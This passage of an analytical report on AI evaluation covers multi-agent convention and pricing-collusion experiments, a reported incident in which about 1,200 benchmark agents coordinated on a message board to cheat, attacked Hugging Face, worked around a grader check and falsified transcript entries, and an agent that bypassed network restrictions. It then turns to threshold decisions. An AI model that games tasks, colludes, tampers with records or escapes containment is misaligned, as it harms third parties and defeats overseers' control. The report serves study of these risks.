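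All four models nevertheless produced groups in which everybody used the same letter. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds to agree as groups of 24. A standard mathematical model of the game predicts this, because a slightly more common letter produces more matches, and agents keep using letters that matched. It also predicts that every letter should win equally often if individual agents have no favourite, but even then some letters won more often than others.

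The clearest results come from a version with only two letters, Q and M. The researchers first asked individual agents with no memory of earlier games to choose a letter, repeating this thousands of times per model. They then ran 40 groups per model. The table shows how often individuals and groups chose M. The last two columns show how many agents that never changed their letter were needed to overturn an existing convention.

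| Model | Individuals choosing M | Groups settling on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference at the start. Individual Llama 3 agents leaned slightly towards Q if anything, yet every group settled on M. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose runs split 26 to 14. A fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the letters. With F and J, Llama 3 groups chose F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

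To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave single Llama 3.1 agents different histories of past games. An agent almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. This treated the two letters nearly alike, and M made up 48.7% of second choices. A preference for M appeared in the third choice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. On average over the eight most common histories, M made up 56% of third choices. M then produced more matches, and its lead grew.

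A test of agents without memories would have missed this bias, but the researchers' analysis shows that a more thorough test of single agents could find it. They claim only that the bias is "not easily deducible" from isolated agents. With two letters, each game has four possible outcomes, so five games have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible histories. With ten letters, each game has 100 possible outcomes, so five games have ten billion possible histories. An evaluator would also need to know which histories occur. Someone predicting the winner from Llama 3.1's second choices would have picked Q.

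The researchers then tested how stable a convention is by taking a group that had already agreed on a letter and making some of its members always choose the other one. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could change a convention. In a Llama 3 group of 48, one committed agent was enough to replace Q with M, while Llama 2 groups of 24 needed a majority of 16 to replace M with Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without committed agents. These figures come from three to ten runs each, and the Llama 3 agents had a memory of only three games, so small differences between models mean little.

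An attacker who took over one agent might therefore influence a whole group, although a letter game is weak evidence of how much. The agents had no reason to prefer one letter over another, but an agent pressed to adopt a harmful practice might have good reasons to refuse. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and every group consisted of copies of one model. Flint Ashery and colleagues recommend testing mixed groups and more serious norms.

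### How pricing agents avoid competition

In the letter game, agents gain by agreeing. Competing sellers each have a reason to break away, which makes it more surprising if they behave as though they had agreed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for two firms over 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

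*q*₁ = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

units and earns (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁. The final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm.

An owner of both firms would charge 1.92 for each product, and each firm would earn 33.75 per period. If one firm then cut its price to 1.66, its profit would rise to about 41 and the other's would fall to about 20. If the firms keep choosing the best reply to each other's price, they end up at the competitive price of 1.47, where each earns 22.29. A firm that expects retaliation therefore has a good reason not to undercut, since it would gain about 7 in one period of undercutting but lose about 11 in one period at the competitive price.

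Fish and colleagues collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024, using GPT-4. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate or avoid price wars. The agents had access to past prices and their own sales, and could write notes for later periods. They could communicate only through their prices, and they weren't told that their competitor was a computer.

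The researchers made 21 runs with each of two prompts. Neither prompt looks like an instruction to collude, but both led to prices above the competitive level. One mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, and prices in those runs averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The other repeated the instruction to protect profits and led to even higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits near the monopoly level.

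Testing one agent alone would have given little warning of collusion. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs when it was alone in a market, which showed that it could handle the pricing task. When asked whether it would lead a seller to collude, ChatGPT firmly said it wouldn't. Even a test against one competitor isn't enough, because agents with the profit-focused prompt charged less when their competitor had the other prompt than when both had the profit-focused one.

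To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations at various points and replaced one agent's notes. Notes about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that the notes affected behaviour. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so avoiding one is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

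The agents also retaliated mildly. With the profit-focused prompt, when one seller cut its price by ten cents, the other's next price was about one cent lower on average. Because prices changed slowly, the reductions added up to about two cents over later periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. The agents may instead have explored low prices too little, which would also leave customers paying too much. However, a large price cut might have provoked a stronger response than the average suggests.

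In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, using only the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The average profit was 27.19, only 43% of the way. The effect was still present after two years of model development, though the newer agents profited less from it.

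Fish and colleagues also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested a different market, where agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and found that they divided the goods between themselves. More recent work includes *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), on markets where firms use different models, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Real markets have more sellers, changing costs and new competitors, so the prices measured in these simple settings are not forecasts of real prices.

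### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The experiments with letters and prices were meant to study interaction, but in July 2026 a large number of agents began to work together while OpenAI was trying to measure them individually. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a known software weakness. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

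The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but the agents shared a service for installing software that did not keep its users' activity separate. Unknown to the benchmark's designers, some tasks were also impossible because the weakness involved couldn't be exploited in the intended way.

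Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. While looking, some noticed traces of other agents, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic grader worked, rather than to steal the answers.

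Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours. They didn't use it because they believed the grader would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents had taken the idea from a paper about the benchmark. The agent that started the board passed it on to a newcomer, which then directed much of the later work. For several days, hundreds of agents tried to get around the supposed check.

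The agents had a clear division of labour. While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached alone.

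Interaction explains only part of this behaviour. Agents were already trying to cheat when they found one another, and a test of a single agent on an impossible task could have revealed that. Interaction gave them other agents' discoveries, a supply of work and a common project, but not every agent joined in. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

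Nobody knows how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. The agents that never joined it are a poor comparison group, because they were less likely to have impossible tasks. A better experiment would rerun the same tasks in a secure copy of the environment, with communication blocked in half of the runs.

The records have gaps and errors too. The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, but these didn't cover all the relevant activity. Agents had also inserted false entries, on a small scale, into roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, far too little time to read all the text, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free.

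OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A LessWrong commenter objected that OpenAI shouldn't get credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and called for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. OpenAI's own report, published in August, drew partly on this investigation, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims.

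The cause of the behaviour is also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The August report did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies, so it can't settle either question. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

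### Was it mainly poor security?

Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that the hacking incidents were essentially security failures. In their view, talk of a "rogue model" makes a company's product look powerful and shifts responsibility from the company to the product. Their argument also covers similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI's.

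The events at OpenAI support much of this. The company ran agents with hacking skills on a shared service that didn't separate its users, and gave some of them impossible tasks. Proper isolation would have prevented the collaboration, whatever the agents were inclined to do, and OpenAI was responsible for that isolation. Words such as "collaborate" and "believe" are convenient descriptions of what the agents did and wrote. Using them doesn't require the agents to have human-like intentions, and doesn't make OpenAI less responsible.

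But weak isolation explains only how the agents could reach one another, not why hundreds of them pursued a common project for days. Different agents might have ignored the board or used it only to ask for technical help. Security staff need to know which behaviour is more likely, because it affects how many barriers they need and what they should monitor. The incident is good evidence that security was poor and that agents can behave this way when security fails. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so, or of whether older models would have behaved differently.

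### 2,002 groups of five

An evaluator who wants to test for such behaviour first has to decide which groups to test. Suppose a company uses ten types of agent in groups of five, and a group can contain several agents of the same type. If only the number of each type matters, the number of possible groups is

(10 + 5 − 1)!/(5! × 9!) = 2,002

If the five positions have different roles, such as planner, programmer and reviewer, and any of the ten types can fill each one, the number of combinations rises to 10⁵, or 100,000. Varying the tools, speaking order or length of run multiplies it further.

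At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per agent run, running each of the 2,002 groups once would cost about $18,000, and covering all 100,000 arrangements would cost $920,000. To rule out a failure rate above 5% in one group at the usual 95% confidence level, however, an evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure. Doing this for all 2,002 groups would cost about $1.1 million, and these prices are for fairly short tasks.

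In practice, a company would use only a few of these groups, and it can test those first. It can also look for pairs of types that work badly together. Six well-chosen groups of five are enough for each of the ten types to meet every other type at least once.

A test with several agents could still miss behaviour that depends on how many there are. In the letter game, five committed agents among 24 could overturn a convention in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but four could not. A test with only four committed agents would have made the convention look secure. A test with ten agents may not show what happens with a thousand, especially if the behaviour starts with something only a few agents in a hundred would do.

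Large groups also provide less data than their size suggests. About 58% of the agents on the July message board joined the attack. If all 1,200 agents had decided independently, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But they read the same messages and gave one another work. By the formula used earlier for repeated runs, a correlation of only 0.1 between their decisions would mean that 1,200 agents provided about as much information as ten independent ones.

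For questions about the group as a whole, even ten overstates the number of observations. Each run gives an evaluator one observation of whether an attack starts, however many agents take part. Likewise, in the letter game, 40 groups of 24 agents produced 40 observations of which letter won, not 960.

### Testing the assembled system

Evaluators can test the whole system before using it, rather than predict the group's behaviour from its parts. They run the agents together in a contained copy of the environment where the agents will work, with their real instructions, tools, permissions and shared services. The evaluators then give the agents realistic jobs and record the behaviour of both the group and each member.

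Such a test can detect large effects with relatively few runs. Suppose a group causes a certain failure in five of ten runs when its members can communicate and in none of ten when they can't. If communication made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. An effect like the one in the letter game, where all 40 Llama 3 groups chose the same letter, would be even easier to detect. The main weakness is that so few runs will usually miss rare failures.

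In the pricing study, Fish and colleagues could restart a simulation at any point, so they got 3,024 comparisons about price-war notes from 42 completed runs. An evaluator could also learn more from each run of a larger group by saving its state just before the agents discover a way to communicate, then continuing from there many times with small changes. These continuations aren't fully independent, because they share a past, but they take much less computation than starting again. They are also a good way to test the effect of one hijacked agent.

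The test environment has to include the parts that seem irrelevant. Evaluators would have missed the message board if they had tested the ExploitGym agents without the shared installation service. They would also have missed it if every task had been solvable, because few agents would have had a reason to look for a way around the tasks. The test also has to run long enough. The attack on Hugging Face began three days after the first message, so an evaluator who stopped after one day would have seen agents sharing ways to cheat but no attack.

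All this makes realistic tests harder to contain. Useful work often requires software downloads, websites and accounts, and each real service is a possible way out of the test. A simulated service is safer but may lack the flaw that agents would exploit in the real one. In July, OpenAI mistakenly thought an evaluation it was running was contained, and it later paused some training and other work because of this and further incidents. Before starting such a test, evaluators should at least check the isolation, for example by having two agents try to exchange a message by any means available. This takes little effort, but it can only find routes that those two agents think of.

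Simulations also tend to leave people out. An employee may notice a strange request and stop it, or approve it because a hundred earlier ones were harmless. Simulated customers may be more patient or predictable than real ones. If one agent recognises that it is being tested, it can tell the others. Even a faithful simulation becomes outdated when a supplier changes a model or somebody edits a prompt, and the pricing experiments show how much a few words can change agents' behaviour.

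Who controls the agents determines whether an evaluator can assemble the real system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under common rules, and open environments such as the internet. It lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to close.

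A single organisation can test its own agents together if it is willing to pay for the runs. To test agents from several organisations, the organisations would have to lend one another their agents or build a shared test site. Competitors may not want to, since an agent's instructions could reveal its owner's business plans. On the open internet, nobody has a list of the other agents, and new ones can arrive the day after the test. An evaluator can invent some likely partners and a few hostile agents, but the results then depend on how closely these resemble agents that nobody has seen yet.

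## Decisions made before the measurements are complete

Companies and governments can't put off every decision until evaluators have finished, because by then the model will be in use or a stronger one will have replaced it. If they decide early, they may restrict a safe system or release a dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a risk that arrives quickly.

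### How likely is likely enough?

A company has to decide whether to treat a new model as having crossed a capability threshold. Let *q* be the probability that it has. *F* is the cost of a false alarm, meaning whatever the company and its users lose if it restricts a safe model. *M* is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm if it releases a dangerous one. Restricting the model costs (1 − *q*)*F* on average, and releasing it costs *qM*. Restricting is cheaper when *qM* is larger than (1 − *q*)*F*, which is the same as

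*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act when the probability of a crossing exceeds 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should act above 10%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, above 1%. A company that waits until the probability exceeds 50% is in effect treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

The company usually has more than two options. If a precaution costs *c* whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents a share *s* of the harm, it is worth taking when *q* exceeds *c*/(*sM*). If a miss would cost $1 billion, monitoring that costs $10 million and prevents a fifth of the harm is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. A delay that costs $300 million and prevents nine tenths of the harm is worthwhile only above 33%. At a probability of 20%, the company should monitor the model but not delay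 it.

The arithmetic is easy, but people who agree on every test result can still disagree about *M* by many orders of magnitude, because some think advanced AI could kill everyone and others think the worst case is an expensive hack. They also disagree about *F*, which some take to include delays to medical advances.

A company's cutoff also depends on how much of the harm it would bear. It loses the revenue from a model it holds back, but others bear much of the harm from one it shouldn't have released. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm but the company would bear only a third of that harm, its cutoff rises from 10% to 25%. Competition can have the same effect. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, holding back prevents only part of the harm, and if that part is a third, the cutoff is again 25%. Every company can make this argument about the others, which is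 a reason to prefer rules that bind all of them.

### When another test is worth the wait

More testing is only useful if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose a company's model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that restricting a safe model would cost $100 million while releasing a dangerous one would cost $900 million. Restricting the model has an expected cost of $80 million and releasing it $180 million, so without further evidence the company should restrict it. Even a perfect test would be worth at most $80 million, because that is the expected cost it would eliminate.

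A realistic test might detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. If the test flags the model, the probability of danger rises to 67%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 5%, below the 10% cutoff, so the company can release the model. Mistakes would still cost $44 million on average, with $8 million from false alarms and $36 million from misses. The test is therefore worth up to $36 million, far more than the $220,000 that Epoch AI spent on one mathematics benchmark.

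A test that detects only half of dangerous models would be worth nothing here, even if it were free. If it found nothing, there would still be a 12% chance that the model was dangerous, so the company would have to restrict the model whatever the result. With these costs, the test has to detect more than 60% of dangerous models before it can change the company's decision. This is a good reason to spend money on elicitation before spending on more runs.

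Delay matters less when the company would restrict the model anyway, because it can test during the restriction. If the model looks safe enough to release, testing it first means holding it back. Suppose the chance of danger is 5%, and *F* and *M* are the losses from a mistake over a year. Holding the model back for the same test is then worthwhile only if the result arrives within about 18 weeks. A trial with human participants could easily take longer.

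The company could also release the model while still testing it. That makes sense if harm builds up slowly and the company can withdraw the model, but not if the model is open-weight, because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold for the automation of its own research. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, describes it in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The worry is that each model helps to build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to check that the new model is safe.

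The best outside evidence on whether Anthropic has reached this line is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed about 15 people and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

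METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

To compare this with a threshold of two, we need a probability, and METR didn't attach one to its range. Assume that the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve (a log-normal distribution) and that the range from 1.3 to 3 has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The median is then √(1.3 × 3), or 1.975, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(3/1.3)/3.92, or 0.213. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the chance of exceeding two is

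1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln 1.975)/0.213) ≈ 48%

If the range covered only 80% of the probability, the answer would still be about 48%, because two is close to the median. By the decision rule, anyone who thinks a miss is even 10% worse than a false alarm should act as if Anthropic had crossed the line.

The public evidence is weaker. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

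Rodriguez considers an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord the strongest she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only one Anthropic didn't redact.

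If Ord's reading is right, the median is 1.4 and, with the same spread as before, the chance of exceeding two drops to about 5%. Someone unsure which reading is right has to average the chances from both, weighted by their confidence in each. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10%, and they would need to be almost 90% confident in the lower reading for the combined chance to fall below it.

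### Does only AI's share count?

Anthropic's threshold concerns progress caused by AI, and METR thinks AI is responsible for only part of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain.

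There are at least two ways to apply the 80%. If the causes add up, AI contributes 80 percentage points of the extra 100% in a doubling. AI alone then makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and the total speed-up would have to exceed 2.25 for AI alone to more than double the pace. If the causes multiply, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of *a*^0.8 when the total speed-up is *a*, and the total would have to exceed about 2.38. The table uses the log-normal curve from above, except that the second row takes its median and spread from the index.

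| What counts towards the threshold | Chance of exceeding two |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, all causes | 48% |
| Anthropic's benchmark index alone, all causes | 37% |
| AI's share, if it is 80% and causes add up | 27% |
| AI's share, if it is 80% and causes multiply | 19% |
| AI's share, if it is 60% and causes add up | 8% |

Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should still act in every row but the last. If a miss is only three times as bad, the cutoff is 25%, and the decision depends on whether the causes add up or multiply, which no further benchmark run would settle.

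In this case, though, a false alarm would probably do little harm. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to better security and closer monitoring, which it would need within months anyway if progress keeps accelerating. A false alarm would mostly mean paying for them too early. The main harm from a miss would be that the company's most capable models were easier to steal, or less closely monitored, when it mattered.

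METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats about the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could make the acceleration look larger than it is, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the figure could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

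### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

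The difference between a best estimate of 1.97 and one of 2.03 hardly matters for the decision, because with errors this large both imply nearly the same probability that the threshold has been crossed. Yet a company that reports only which side of the threshold it is on would announce opposite results. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Publishing the probability of a crossing, along with the probability at which the company would act, would have been better still.

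METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

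Anthropic then addressed the question in a filing for its stock market launch, and accounts of the filing differ. Rodriguez writes that the company declared the threshold crossed, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic may soon cross it but has not yet found that any current model does. In both accounts, the company's judgement depends partly on what it expects from future models. That seems sensible for a threshold about speed, because safeguards that take months to build have to be ready for the next model.

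### Evidence that only insiders can see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

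Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about.

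McCandlish's second argument is somewhat persuasive, although it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. It is an argument against publishing the evidence, but more people could still see it in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report and subpoena it if necessary. A second team of evaluators with the same access would also help, because METR's staff didn't fully agree on how to interpret what they saw.

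Anthropic withheld from METR a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR's access still changed the estimate. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. With a median of 1.7 and the index's own spread, the chance of exceeding two would be about 15%, compared with 37% for 1.9. Outsiders who could use only public models could reasonably have reached a different decision.

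### Asking staff how fast they work

Companies also ask their own staff how much AI helps them, which is quick and cheap. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, users of its best unreleased model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up differs from the company's.

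The second problem would remain even if every answer were accurate. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. With *k* at 12, AI would have to help with about 55% of the work to double the overall speed. If it helped with 30%, the gain would be less than 40%. Twelve-fold gains for individuals and a doubling for the company are therefore quite compatible, but the polls can't tell us which share is right.

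People also misjudge their own speed. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to the effect of AI today. But the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

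Anthropic's earlier claim of a four-fold productivity gain from Mythos met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and calls that very unlikely.

Records of finished work don't rely on self-assessment, but interpreting them requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code hasn't become more verbose. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

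In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff when it assessed the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the assessment and found that the published argument didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

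If all 16 had agreed and were a random sample, up to 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, by the rule for a row of failures. A larger survey would only measure opinion more precisely. The staff could all have missed the same ability if they had all tried the model on the same kind of work.

A survey like this can still be a useful warning. If several researchers report that a model has begun to do work they thought was years away, the company should run a proper test. A survey is much weaker evidence that a model *hasn't* reached a threshold, which is what Anthropic needed to show.

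### Setting the alarm below the threshold

Tests can fail to detect a dangerous ability, and how often they fail depends on how far the system is past the threshold. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han model this by ranking tests by the severity of the danger they can detect. Each level of danger has a test sensitivity, the rate at which evaluators detect that a system has reached it. The model uses these rates to calculate the average error in the estimated danger and the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold.

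A simple version has ten levels of danger with one test for each. A system at level 8 can pass the first eight tests, but each test reveals the ability only half the time, and the evaluator takes the highest level detected as the estimate. The estimate is 8 half the time, 7 a quarter of the time, and lower otherwise. It is never too high, and on average it is about one level too low.

If the threshold is level 7 and the system has only just reached it, only one test can reveal the crossing, so the evaluator misses it half the time. If the system is at level 8, two tests can reveal the crossing, and the chance of a miss falls to 25%. At level 10, the chance is about 6%. Evaluators are therefore most likely to miss a crossing soon after it happens, when there would still be time to prepare.

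A safety margin means acting at a level below the dangerous one. If the company acts on any result at level 5 or above, a system at level 7 has three chances to raise the alarm, and the risk of a miss drops from 50% to 12.5%. But there would be more false alarms, since the company would also act on half of the systems at level 5 and three quarters of those at level 6. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the margin would be justified under the decision rule unless systems at levels 5 and 6 were much more common than systems at level 7.

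All this assumes the tests fail independently. If a poor scaffold makes the agent fail at every level, three chances are no better than one. The margin then has to come from something else, such as an allowance based on how much earlier models improved with better elicitation.

Companies can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Each company chooses the size of its margin, so two signatories could see the same results and reach different decisions.

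### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI made a precautionary decision in August 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It classified the model as Critical on 1 September, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, and two days later began a release whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

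In terms of the rule, OpenAI acted on an unpublished *q* that was presumably well below certainty. If Astra had turned out not to be Critical, OpenAI would have lost only some internal work over 25 days. The later classification doesn't prove that the first decision was right, because that depends on what OpenAI knew at the time. But the case does show that a company can act before a test has established that a model is dangerous.

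"Cannot rule out" would be a poor rule if companies applied it literally. Evaluations rarely establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, so companies would have to restrict every strong model. Companies need to state how probable it must be that a model has crossed a capability threshold before they restrict it, or at least which results would bring that probability below the cutoff.

OpenAI's other pauses that year came after agents had already got out of control. *Path to Astra* also says the company stopped some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI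 models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models.

Incidents are more persuasive than test scores because the behaviour has already occurred in the real world, but this evidence arrives only after somebody has had to deal with the consequences. The September pause included evaluations, so it cut off some of the evidence that OpenAI would need to decide when to resume. A better pause might exempt tests that run in a more secure environment.

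Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company's rewritten scaling policy dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument is that a pause prevents little harm if a rival carries on. This may be correct, but the decision then depends on an estimate of the competitor's capabilities, and Anthropic has even less evidence about those than about its own.

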